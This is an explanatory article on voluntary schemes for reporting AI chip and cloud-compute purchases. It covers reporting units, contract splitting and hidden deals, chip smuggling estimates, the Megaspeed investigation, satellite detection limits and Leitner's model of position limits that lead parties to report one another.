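# Voluntary disclosure and reporting of AI compute purchases

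## What a compute purchase is and who could report it

Under voluntary schemes for disclosing and reporting AI compute purchases, buyers and sellers of AI chips or computing capacity tell an outside body about their contracts, although no law requires them to. "Compute" means the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models, whether they own the chips or rent the capacity. The outside body, called a reporting body, may be a register, a private intermediary or a government agency. It keeps a tally of each party's commitments and may also set a limit that is either non-binding or too high to be reached in normal trade.

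Interest in such schemes starts from the fact that AI chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this makes compute a particularly effective point of intervention for governments, and they describe it as easy to measure, report and verify. That description fits chips but is less obviously true of contracts, as the path of a single batch of chips shows.

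### From the designer to the user

Nvidia, the American chip designer, holds an estimated 80 to 95 percent of the AI chip market, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025). Suppose it receives an order for 800 H100 data-centre chips. Nvidia typically sells to partner companies, such as Supermicro, which build the chips into servers. A server usually holds eight chips, so the order becomes 100 servers. The server maker sells these to an AI laboratory or a cloud provider, sometimes through several layers of distributors and resellers. On a large order, the buyer, the server maker and Nvidia often negotiate together, so Nvidia learns where the chips are supposed to go. On a small order through a distributor, Nvidia may know little more than which company paid the invoice.

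Nvidia's *Segment Information*, from its filing for fiscal 2026, separates direct customers (distributors and server makers as well as cloud providers and AI developers) from indirect customers further along the supply chain. Nvidia knows exactly whom it invoices but has to estimate where the end customers are. It estimates that 76 percent of the data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan belonged to end customers in the United States and Europe.

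Further down the supply chain, each party knows only its direct suppliers and customers. A server maker knows how many chips came in and who received the finished machines, while a distributor often knows nothing beyond the next buyer. Grunewald and Fist attribute part of this ignorance to US export law, under which an exporter faces criminal penalties only for a wilful breach. A company that has done the minimum checks gains little legal benefit from learning more.

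Suppose the 100 servers go to a data-centre operator that keeps 320 chips for its own work and rents out the other 480. The operator knows where the machines are and a good deal about how its customers use them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists hardware configuration, hours of chip use, types of chip, network layout, power draw and bandwidth among the things that cloud providers already record for commercial reasons. But the name on the account may belong to a subsidiary, or to an intermediary that sublets the capacity. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which come from banking, address that gap by requiring a supplier to establish who its customer is. Even then, the operator does not know what the same customer rents from its competitors, so only the customer knows how much it rents in total.

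Two years later the operator sells 160 of its chips second-hand. Neither Nvidia nor the server maker is a counterparty (a party to the contract) in that sale, and unless someone tells them, their records still show the chips with the first owner. Such discrepancies can be large. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites Bloomberg reporting that Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since its founding in 2023, while Nvidia's own check of the company's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. Nobody has proved where the remaining 50,000 are, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China. The case does show that a seller's delivery records and an on-site inventory are separate pieces of evidence, and that someone had to inspect the sites to compare them.

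### Buying and renting

A compute purchase is any contract that gives a party AI chips or the use of them. In a chip sale, the buyer becomes the owner of the chips, which usually come already installed in servers. A resale transfers those chips to a new owner. In a cloud lease, the chips stay in the provider's data centre and the customer uses them there, often paying by the hour. Under a reserved-capacity contract, the provider holds a stated quantity for the customer over months or years, and the customer normally pays for the full quantity even if it uses less.

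A reporting body that added up contracts would count the 480 rented chips in the example twice, once in the sale to the operator and again in the leases to its customers. To avoid this, it would need to record what each party owns separately from what it can use, and subtract capacity rented out from the second figure.

The difference between owning and renting has also mattered in law. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that, from 2023, companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips but apparently could rent time on them in other countries. (BIS is the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls.) The article also reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose up the list of chip importers. A register of chip sales would have shown chips going to data centres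 in Malaysia, but not who was using them.

### The units of a report

The simplest report is a count of chips, but it is also the easiest to misread because chip models differ so much in performance. US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting servers that Epoch AI estimates held roughly 80,000 chips. Because many were the newer B200, Epoch converts the total to about 141,000 "H100-equivalents", a unit based on operations per second. Operations per second is a better measure of capacity, but the figure depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit ones.

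US export rules avoid this problem by using total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length. For the H100, that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, and the 8-bit figures give the same result. TPP can be added across different chip models. The threshold in the US export rule of November 2026 is 12 million TPP, which equals 759 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800). The Vanguard USA (2026), citing TechCrunch, rounds this to about 750.

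All these units describe what the hardware could do. Chip-hours and total operations describe what somebody did with it. A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour, and cloud providers already bill in units of this kind. For total operations, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the calculation that a provider would carry out for each customer:

total operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

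Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that the chips achieve. The provider then adds up all the customer's jobs over the period and checks the total against the chip-hours on the bill. The table applies each unit to the batch of 800. The last two rows are calculated assuming that all the chips run for 30 days, and the last row also assuming that they achieve 40 percent utilisation.

| Unit | The batch of 800 H100s | Main weakness |
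|---|---|---|
| Chip count | 800 | Treats old and new models alike |
| Operations per second (16-bit) | about 7.9 × 10¹⁷ | Changes with the bit length |
| TPP | about 12.6 million | Leaves out memory and the links between chips |
| Chip-hours | 576,000 | Needs the chip model beside it |
| Total operations | about 8 × 10²³ | Depends on an estimate of utilisation |

The choice of measure affects when a purchase can be reported. The parties to a chip sale can state a chip count or a TPP figure on the day they sign, but chip-hours and total operations can be known only after the chips have been used. Total operations also depend on utilisation, which a provider may have no good way of knowing if it does not look into its customer's work. At 50 percent utilisation instead of 40, the same hardware would perform a quarter more operations in a month.

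### What the information is for

The most common purpose in this literature is oversight of large training runs. A regulator that wants to know who is training a very large model needs each customer's total operations, or data from which to estimate them. A provider may see only part of a customer's computing, so a customer can stay under a threshold by dividing its work among several providers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore pairs the calculation above with a platform on which providers would share information.

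For export control, the number of chips matters less than who ends up with them, which company owns that party, and where both are located. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The width of that range is a reason to want better records, but smugglers are the least likely to provide them voluntarily.

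Agreements to slow or pause AI development would require the most complete reporting. The parties would want to know about nearly every large cluster, because a single unreported one could defeat the agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which an inspector first establishes how much compute a party used and then how much of it the party's declared uses explain, ideally all of it. Purchase records would help establish how many chips there are to account for, but not how they were used.

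The remaining purpose is financial. A provider that reserves capacity for a customer, or a bank that lends against such a contract, runs the risk that the customer has signed more contracts than it can pay for. Operations and TPP are of little use for assessing this risk. The reporting body would need the amount and due date of each payment the customer owes under its contracts, across all of its providers and lenders, none of whom can see the others' files.

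### The choices in a scheme

Every scheme has to specify whether the seller, the buyer or both report. If both report the same contract (two-sided reporting), the body receiving the reports can compare them. Sastry and colleagues discuss reports from cloud providers and from AI developers, as well as an international register of chips. A report can contain only a name and a quantity, or it can also give the price, duration, location and intended use. More detail does not always make a report more reliable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a register in which data-centre operators record each job's model, project and size, and whether the job is training or ordinary use. It finds that a dishonest party could probably still cheat, for instance by splitting one job into several.

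The reports may go to an industry-run body, a national agency or an international one. The parties might report at signature, at delivery, every month, or only when a total crosses a threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which providers keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without any access to the customer's data or code. Deciding who may see the reports is more sensitive, because a list of who has bought how much roughly reveals each company's plans. Sastry and colleagues count the leakage of strategic and commercial information among the main risks of governing compute. A report might lead to a published total, to an inspection or to nothing. At the strictest end, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have cloud providers refuse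 compute above a threshold to any user whose identity they had not verified.

A report of any kind can be voluntary, conditional or mandatory. It is voluntary if a party can stay silent without losing any benefit that the law or the scheme offers, conditional if the party reports in exchange for a benefit, and mandatory if silence brings a penalty. The Semiconductor Industry Association says some chip companies have voluntarily taken extra measures against smuggling, including audits of distributors' sales data, though this is more checking than reporting. As Grunewald and Fist point out, the association does not name the companies or say which of them does what, so outsiders cannot check the claim. The US rule of November 2026 is a current example of conditional reporting. It exempts companies with US headquarters from needing a licence for chips sent to five countries but, as Katten's *Commerce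 Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains, requires monthly reports from them. How voluntary a conditional scheme feels depends on the benefit. If a buyer cannot get chips any other way, conditional reporting is hard to distinguish from mandatory reporting.

Voluntary commitments have been common in US federal AI policy since 2023, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) recounts. The latest prominent one is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The one-page accord commits each company to internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor and an independent committee of the board. The text, most of which appears in The Western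 Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), does not commit the companies to report chips, computing capacity or contracts for either, even though one signatory, Nvidia, sells chips. The only reports it mentions go to the board committee. It sets no penalties, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes.

### Advisory and slack limits

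A reporting body that keeps a tally can also set a position limit, which is the most contracts, or the largest total, that it will register for one party. Writers on the subject often call such a limit "non-binding", which has two largely unrelated meanings.

Lawyers call a limit non-binding if breaking it carries no legal penalty. This is an advisory limit, such as a recommended speed on a road sign. Economists call a limit non-binding in equilibrium if it is enforced but lies above what the parties reach in normal trade. This is a slack limit, such as a strict speed limit of 200 kilometres an hour on a road that carries only lorries.

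Suppose the limit is 40 million TPP, buyers ordinarily stop at 25 million, and one buyer signs contracts for 50 million. If the limit is advisory, the reporting body records the excess and may publish it, but the contracts go ahead. If the limit is slack, the body refuses to register whatever would take the buyer past 40 million, and the buyer loses anything that depends on registration, such as a licence or a court's willingness to enforce the contract. As long as everyone stays at 25 million, an observer sees no difference between the two. Under a slack limit, however, the threat of refusal may affect what people sign even if it is never carried out. An advisory limit carries no such threat and has to work through reputation or the information the report gives other people. The leading formal model of reporting schemes, which the economist Yaron Leitner published in 2012 about financial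 contracts, relies on a slack limit, so its results do not extend to an advisory one without further argument.

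## Why two-party deals escape observation

Either kind of limit requires a tally, but some contracts are left out because only their signatories know about them. A deal is hidden if its two parties know about it but nobody else who needs to know does. Who needs to know depends on what the information is for, so a lease that a cloud provider's auditors have read may still be hidden from a bank about to lend to the provider's customer.

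Hidden deals differ from secret prices, false reports and smuggling, though the four are easy to confuse. When a price is secret, outsiders still know that the contract exists. When a report is false, the body that receives it can compare it with a delivery note or the other party's account, but a hidden deal leaves that body with nothing to compare. Smuggling concerns the path of the goods, and smugglers can carry chips across a border after a sale that every party recorded correctly. A hidden deal can be lawful, since a company that rents computing capacity usually has no duty to tell third parties about it.

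### The missing total

Each contract stands in the seller's books and in the buyer's, so it is rarely a secret in the everyday sense. What is missing is the sum. If a buyer takes q₁ chips from the first seller, q₂ from the second and so on, it ends up with

Q = q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ

The first seller knows q₁ and what it sold to its other customers. No seller knows Q.

Suppose a register covers every contract for more than 10,000 chips, and a buyer takes 4,000 from each of four sellers. The buyer now has 16,000 chips that nobody had to report, and nobody has lied or broken a rule. The same four sellers could have supplied up to 40,000 chips this way. Lowering the threshold to 3,000 would cover all four contracts, but the buyer could still avoid reporting by splitting the 16,000 among six sellers. In general, a buyer who wants Q chips can avoid a per-contract threshold of T by finding at least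 Q/T willing sellers. The buyer can also split the purchase over time. Under the 10,000 threshold, four orders of 4,000 from one seller would go unreported unless the seller had to keep a running total.

The remedy is to apply the threshold to the buyer's total purchases rather than to each contract. But the register must then also include small contracts and record which ones belong to the same buyer.

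The simplest way for a buyer to hide its total compute purchases is to split them among several suppliers, and limits that each supplier applies to its own business do not prevent this. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, Nvidia requires its cloud partners to keep their Chinese business to 49 percent of the services they offer. Each partner can check this from its own books, but a Chinese customer could rent from ten partners without any of them breaching the cap or learning how much it had rented in total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that a customer refused by one provider can divide its demand among others, or move part of it to another jurisdiction. When only the buyer knows the total, governments can be expected to rely on what it reports. The same paper finds that the European Union, the United States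 and the United Kingdom have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

A buyer can also order under several names. If four subsidiaries of one company buy 4,000 chips each, a register that receives every contract still lists four medium-sized buyers. It shows a single buyer of 16,000 chips only if it also records that one parent owns all four, which know-your-customer rules try to establish. A buyer without subsidiaries can get the same effect by ordering through a reseller, because the seller's records name only the reseller.

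The intermediaries in these deals also change. On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, on its Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. It also added six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, all of which an official linked to Megaspeed, according to Daily Sabah's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at center of Nvidia crisis*. These were the first additions to the list since October 2025. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that procurement networks keep moving to new intermediaries, so a list that stops growing covers fewer and fewer of the relevant companies.

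Sales records don't show who rents computing power, and a customer can rent more without a new contract. Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others*, which summarises documents that Reuters obtained, describes a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and an order of $1.52 billion for another 440. Both deals involved Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. They were amendments to an existing agreement to supply computing power, so a register of only new contracts would have missed them.

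### Who is harmed, and who would rather keep quiet

A hidden deal can harm others who have contracts with the same buyer or seller. Suppose a young AI company expects revenue of $300 million over three years and signs a reserved-capacity contract that commits it to pay $200 million. The provider considers this safe. The company then signs identical contracts with two more providers, who make the same judgement, and now owes $600 million. If it can pay only from its revenue and splits that equally, each provider receives $100 million, half of what it is owed. Sellers can also overcommit. An operator with 10,000 chips may reserve 5,000 for each of three customers, who find out only when they all want their chips at once.

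The first provider in this example would want its contract on record, because a second provider that knew of it would probably ask for a deposit or refuse to sign. It would also want to know about any contracts the company signs later. Only the company gains from keeping its contracts private. A provider that takes payment in advance has less incentive to seek disclosure, since it bears little of the risk.

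Secured lending can create claims that outsiders can see. In 2024, for example, Apex lent money to Megaspeed through Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, which pledged its entire business as collateral, Daily Sabah reports. Corporate filings record Apex's security interest but not its amount, so in the terms used above, the amount is secret but the deal is not hidden. Anyone else considering a loan to Speedmatrix can learn that another creditor already has a claim on the whole business.

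The incentives change when the harm falls on outsiders. Suppose the register refuses any contract that would take a buyer past 12,000 chips, and the buyer of 16,000 pays all four sellers in full. If the fourth contract had been reported, the seller would have lost a sale of 4,000 chips and the buyer would have gone without them, so both do better by not reporting it. Any harm from the larger holding falls on people who were not party to the contracts and may not know about them. Diverting chips in breach of export controls creates similar incentives, because the seller is paid wherever the chips go.

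The same contract can pose risks to both the counterparties and outsiders. Customers who have paid a cloud company in advance want to know whether it has promised the same machines to somebody else. A government wants to know who those customers are, and they may be much less willing to help with that. A reporting scheme that relies on self-interest can therefore use the motive counterparties already have when they are at risk, but when only outsiders are at risk, it has to create a motive by rewarding reports or penalising failure to report.

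### What is known about unobserved chips

Researchers have tried harder to measure smuggling into China than any other part of the hidden trade. In June 2025, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips there in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The estimate comes from a probabilistic model that extrapolates from known cases.

The cases came mainly from six news outlets, whose reports included a $120 million order for servers holding 2,400 H100s. The researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers gave their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and listings for separate cards averaged about 400. Together the listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable.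 Sellers can advertise chips they don't have, and two sellers can advertise the same chips.

The paper states at one point that the evidence strongly suggests at least 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, although its model's range starts at 10,000. In October 2023, the same researchers had estimated a 50 percent chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024, assuming a concerted effort. Their later median is about eleven times that number.

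Epoch AI's more recent median estimate of 660,000 covers the period through 2025 and counts H100-equivalents rather than chips, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the 140,000. Both estimates have a wide range because nobody has the records needed for a count, and researchers have to infer the unseen trade from the part that journalists happened to find.

The methods sellers described to reporters include two of the routes above. Most of those interviewed worked with several distributors and used shell companies abroad, which hides the buyer and the total. They also relabelled shipments as tea or toys, which hides the goods. Few outsiders can detect either. Grunewald and Fist report that the Bureau of Industry and Security had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. They contrast China with Ukraine, where soldiers recovered Russian weapons and researchers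 could trace the chips inside. Nobody in China has both a comparable chance to examine the hardware and a reason to publish what they find.

### The Megaspeed investigation

The inquiries into Megaspeed suggest how much work it takes to reconstruct such deals afterwards. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* summarises a New York Times investigation that traced the company to an offshore unit created in Singapore in 2023 by 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm. The newspaper estimated that Megaspeed spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia processors.

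By then two governments were already investigating. According to the Department of Justice (2026), the US Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for records of its direct or indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia's invoices would not have been enough, because they name only its direct customers. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises together.

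Singapore had been investigating Megaspeed and several other companies since February 2025. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) states that Singapore first learned of the American interest in Megaspeed through the June inspection. For some months, then, both governments had been looking into Megaspeed, and at least Singapore did not know about the other's inquiry.

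The Singapore police investigated whether servers shipped through the city to Malaysia had then gone elsewhere, contrary to the companies' declarations. They could not tell from the declarations alone and needed records from the places where the servers came from and where they ended up. The ministry says that Supermicro, the American server maker, gave limited cooperation and that repeated requests to the US authorities produced little. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence of a declaration offence by Megaspeed's former chief executive. In November 2026, 21 months after they began, they were still investigating the company and six other people.

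Malaysia's permit rules also leave a gap. The country requires no permit to import AI chips and has required one to re-export high-performance American chips only since July 2025, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. In November 2026 the Malaysian trade ministry was checking with customs whether any of the imported chips had left the country, and it had announced no finding.

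None of these official statements establishes that Megaspeed diverted chips to China. The Commerce Department based the Entity List additions on the risk of diversion, according to Business Standard's *Explained*, and the two US departments' joint statement refers to criminal conduct that "may have occurred". Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it has hired a US law firm to inventory all its processors. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

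The documents that Reuters obtained record $13.3 billion in deals. That total includes customer deposits, data-centre agreements and loans as well as equipment orders, so it is not comparable with the earlier $2 billion. Business Today notes that the documents do not identify who used the computing capacity, establish whether Chinese firms had remote access to it, or show that anyone shipped the hardware to China. It also cites a press report of restricted Nvidia chips at a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed. Even with one company's internal records, outsiders could see very little beyond its contracts with its direct customers.

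### Whether large clusters can stay hidden

One objection is that contracts hardly matter because nobody can hide a large cluster of AI chips. It needs a building, a power supply and a lot of cooling, all of which researchers can look for.

Satellite images can usually reveal a single large site. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s draw. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large chiller plants that look out of place on a building of some 2,000 square metres. At a tenth of the size, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a test in which a program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and the test assumed no concealment.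 With active concealment, they think even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape notice, though this would be difficult at the upper end.

The buyer with four suppliers would not need to conceal anything. If each supplier houses its 4,000 chips at a different site, the buyer has four sites of about 4 megawatts each, all below the limit. Splitting the chips up makes it harder to use them together on one large training run, so the objection still mostly holds for such a run. It is much weaker for a developer who runs many smaller jobs, and training methods that need less communication between sites are weakening it further.

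Legal thresholds can lie far below what a satellite can detect. The Vanguard USA reports that the US rule of November 2026 applies a threshold of 12 million TPP at one data centre or across linked ones. That corresponds to about 759 H100s, which draw less than one megawatt. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide exceed a tenth of a megawatt. A customer's 759 chips may also occupy a small part of a much larger building that is already known.

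Outside estimates link more AI chips to owners than to locations. Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about 78 percent, to the companies that own them. Its catalogue of data centres, which covers only large and visible sites, accounts for 15 percent of the chips. Epoch attributes 1.12 million of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner to China, and the rest to smaller companies and unknown holders. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these too, leaving perhaps a million untraced.

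The owner of a chip is often not its user. For example, Speedmatrix is a tenant that brings its own servers into data centres it rents, according to The Business Times. A satellite image would show the landlord's building, and company filings valued the tenant's assets at about $2.14 billion at the end of 2024, Daily Sabah reports. An observer couldn't learn from either whose work the machines were doing. Power records don't settle this either, because a climate simulation or a financial model can draw a steady load much like that of AI training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often a detector based on power use would confuse these workloads.

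The Straits Times reports that people in Malaysia's data-centre industry believe about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. They can only estimate, because Malaysian rules do not require data centres to disclose their end users. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. This would give the authorities a better count of the hardware but would not identify the customers.

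## A mechanism that makes parties report each other

A start-up that promises the same revenue to three cloud providers resembles the American insurer AIG before 2008. AIG sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay the buyer if some borrower fails to repay. A bank that bought one might know that AIG had enough capital to honour it, but not how many other banks held the same promise. *Inducing Agents to Report Hidden Trades* (Leitner, 2012) studies whether a central body could learn about every such contract from only what the parties choose to tell it. In Leitner's model, which does not include compute, the central body can do so if it sets the right position limit, because each party then has reason to fear a counterparty it has not reported.

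### Who insures whom

A large number of firms each start with one dollar and a project that only that firm can run. A firm that invests its dollar receives R dollars at the end, where R is more than 1. Halfway through, the project is equally likely to pay out L dollars or to need another L dollars to continue, where L is less than 1. If the firm can't find the money, the project ends and is worth nothing. If a firm invests only part of its dollar, all these amounts shrink in proportion.

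The firms are of two types, and whenever the projects of one type pay out L, those of the other type need L. Two firms of different types can therefore insure each other by agreeing at the start that whichever has the surplus will pay L to the other. One such contract covers a firm completely, so it can invest its whole dollar and end up with R. With R = 2 and L = 0.45, a firm on its own would have to keep about 31 cents in reserve and invest the other 69, and it would expect to end up with 1.69 dollars instead of 2. It can't borrow halfway through instead, because Leitner assumes that nobody can enforce repayment out of the final proceeds.

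A firm that fails to pay what it owes loses its project but keeps any cash it has. This strongly deters a firm that has invested its dollar, because not paying would save it L but lose it R. But outsiders can't tell whether a firm has invested its dollar or spent it. A firm that has spent the dollar has an empty project and loses nothing when that project closes, so it can plan a strategic default, taking on obligations it doesn't intend to meet. According to Leitner, adding prison or a ruined reputation to the penalty would not change the argument as long as the total penalty is finite.

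Contracts are nonexclusive, so a firm can sign similar ones with several other firms. Firms meet in pairs over many rounds, and new firms arrive in each round. Nobody can observe what a counterparty signed earlier or will sign later. Leitner suggests several reasons: firms may sign in secret, trading may be too fast to follow, or the contracts may be visible but too complicated to understand.

### What a defaulter gains

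Suppose a firm spends its dollar and signs x contracts. Half the time its type has the shortfall, and each of its x counterparties pays it L. The other half of the time it owes xL, has nothing to pay with and defaults on every contract. Its expected total is

1 + xL/2

An honest firm gets R. Default therefore doesn't pay as long as 1 + xL/2 is no greater than R, or

x ≤ 2(R − 1)/L

With R = 2 and L = 0.45, the right-hand side is 4.44. A defaulter gains 1.90 dollars with four contracts and 2.125 dollars with five, compared with 2 dollars for an honest party. The position limit is the right-hand side rounded down to a whole number, here 4, with a minimum of 1.

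So far this only gives the largest number of contracts that the body can safely allow. The harder part is to show that firms will report their contracts, which matters because the limit does not restrict unreported ones.

### Why each side reports the other

When two firms meet, each tells the body whom it has met. The body advises a firm to sign unless its counterparty has already reached the limit. If they sign, each reports the contract and the body adds it to the other firm's tally, so a firm's tally depends on what its counterparties report. The body also tells each firm confidentially whether the other has reported. Everyone else learns only which firms have reached the limit.

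Suppose firms A and B sign a contract and both report it. Each can now sign three more, for a total of four. Both stop at one because defaulting on four contracts is worth less to a firm than honouring one.

Now suppose neither A nor B reports their contract. B's tally is still empty, so B can sign four more contracts and default on all five. The five contracts are worth 2.125 dollars to B, so A should expect B to do so. If A has invested its dollar, its project will fail whenever it needs B's payment, which is half the time. A's expected total falls from 2 dollars to 1. B faces the same danger from A, so neither will sign unless both report.

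B doesn't benefit from staying silent while A reports. A's tally stays empty, and the body tells A so. A can then sign four more contracts and default, leaving B among the unpaid firms.

The table shows how this changes with the limit, still with R = 2 and L = 0.45. An honest firm gets 2.00 in every row, before any reporting cost.

| Position limit | Default with every contract reported | Default with one contract unreported | What firms do |
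|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 contract: 1.225 | 2 contracts: 1.45 | Nobody fears default, so nobody reports |
| 3 | 3 contracts: 1.675 | 4 contracts: 1.90 | The same |
| 4 | 4 contracts: 1.90 | 5 contracts: 2.125 | Each side insists on reporting |
| 5 | 5 contracts: 2.125 | 6 contracts: 2.35 | Default pays anyway, so nobody signs |

With a limit of 1 or 3, a pair that stays silent is safe and avoids making two reports. But every other pair can reason the same way. If they all stay silent, the tallies remain empty and the limit no longer restrains anyone.

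Leitner (2007) works through a smaller case in an earlier draft, *A Theory of an Intermediary with Nonexclusive Contracts*. Each firm has $100, each contract promises $30, and an honest firm ends up with $139. Defaulting on two contracts leaves a firm with $130, and defaulting on three leaves it with $145. A limit of 2 works because a firm with one unreported contract could enter three in total and profit from defaulting, which gives the other party a reason to report. A limit of 1 doesn't work because the firm could enter only two in total, too few to make default profitable, so the other party would have no reason to report.

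The right limit is sensitive to the values of R and L. If R is 2, a limit of 4 is correct only when L is above 0.40 and no higher than 0.50. At L = 0.51, four contracts are already enough to make default worthwhile. At L = 0.40, even five are not, so it is again safe not to report. A body that estimated L badly could therefore end up with widespread default or no reports. The model rules out this error by assuming that the body knows both R and L.

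### Why the limit has to be slack

Each firm in the example signs one contract, although the limit is 4. Because each firm could sign more, it poses a risk to any counterparty that fails to report it.

The limit is slack whenever R is at least 1 + L. If honest business is less profitable than that, one additional contract is enough to make default attractive. For example, with R = 1.30 and L = 0.45, the formula gives 1.33, so the limit is 1. A firm with one unreported contract can then hold two in total, which bring it 1.45 dollars if it defaults, compared with 1.30 for an honest firm. The limit here equals the number of contracts firms sign anyway, and the threat still works. In general, the limit rises with R, because firms have more to lose, and falls with L, because each broken promise brings in more.

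Leitner applies this to regulation. A regulator that wants banks to report voluntarily relies on them to discipline one another, and a limit that is too strict can remove their reason to do so. But a limit one step too high makes default profitable for everybody, so looser limits aren't generally better.

### Collusion and the cost of reporting

If firms could not collude, the body could manage without a slack limit. It could allow each firm one contract and punish a firm that failed to report by giving only that firm's counterparty room to sign more contracts and default. Alternatively, the two firms could write a clause that voids their contract unless the body certifies that both reported it. Either arrangement works against one silent firm but fails if both agree to stay silent, because the body then doesn't know there is anything to punish and the firms can leave out the clause. The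 body therefore has to give every firm, in advance, the room to cheat.

This makes the scheme collusion-proof, meaning that two firms can't profit by agreeing between themselves not to report. They can promise each other not to sign anything else, but neither can check, and each would gain by breaking the promise. Leitner contrasts this with schemes in which an employer has members of a team inform on one another. The team members can agree to shirk and to report each other as working hard, which harms the employer. Two colluding firms have no such common victim, because a firm that defaults does so on all its contracts, including the one with its fellow conspirator.

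Two firms might still try to make a secret contract safe with collateral, which in the model is cash they place with a third party. But because all the other firms sign contracts without collateral, each of the two could still promise a great deal elsewhere. In the example, they would therefore have to back the secret promise in full. Each would set aside about 18 cents and invest the remaining 82, and an honest firm would end up with $1.82 instead of $2. If reporting is cheap, this loss is far larger than the cost of a report.

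Leitner's proof assumes a reporting cost close to zero. The 2007 draft also gives a formula for a small fee f per report, again for the case without collateral. When signing itself costs nothing, the limit is the whole-number part of

(R − 1 − f)/(L/2 − f)

A fee makes default slightly less profitable, because a defaulter must pay the fee on each contract it reports. In the example, a fee of 3 cents leaves the limit at 4, and a fee of 4 cents raises it to 5.

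Leitner acknowledges in the 2007 draft that the mechanism also has a stable equilibrium in which nobody reports and every firm relies on collateral. If other firms do not report, a counterparty's tally doesn't show what it has signed, so a single pair has little reason to start reporting. The mechanism can sustain reporting once firms expect it of one another, but the model does not explain how they come to expect it.

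### Why the body keeps the tallies secret

Leitner shows that publishing the tallies, so that every firm could check a prospective counterparty, would defeat the scheme whenever the limit is slack. An honest firm needs only one contract, so if A learns that B has already signed one, A will conclude that B plans to default and will refuse to deal. Every other firm will do the same, so B can't sign a second reported contract even though the official limit is 4.

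The effective limit is now 1. If A and B keep a contract secret, each can add only one more, and two contracts don't make default worthwhile. Neither then needs to fear that the other will default, so neither reports the contract. The body must therefore publish only the names of firms that have reached the limit, so a public bulletin board could not replace it.

The argument assumes that a firm that sees an earlier report believes it, a situation that never arises when everyone is honest. It also assumes that an honest firm has no use for a second contract. A firm with ordinary reasons to sign several would look less suspicious, but the formal result does not cover that case.

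Secrecy also requires the body to keep to a rule that it will later want to break. When a second report about B arrives, the body knows that B is almost certainly planning a default, and it would do best to stop B or warn the next counterparty. But if firms expected the body to step in, the effective limit would again be 1 and they would stop reporting. The body must therefore commit in advance to letting B sign up to four contracts. Leitner assumes that it can make this commitment and doesn't say what would enforce it.

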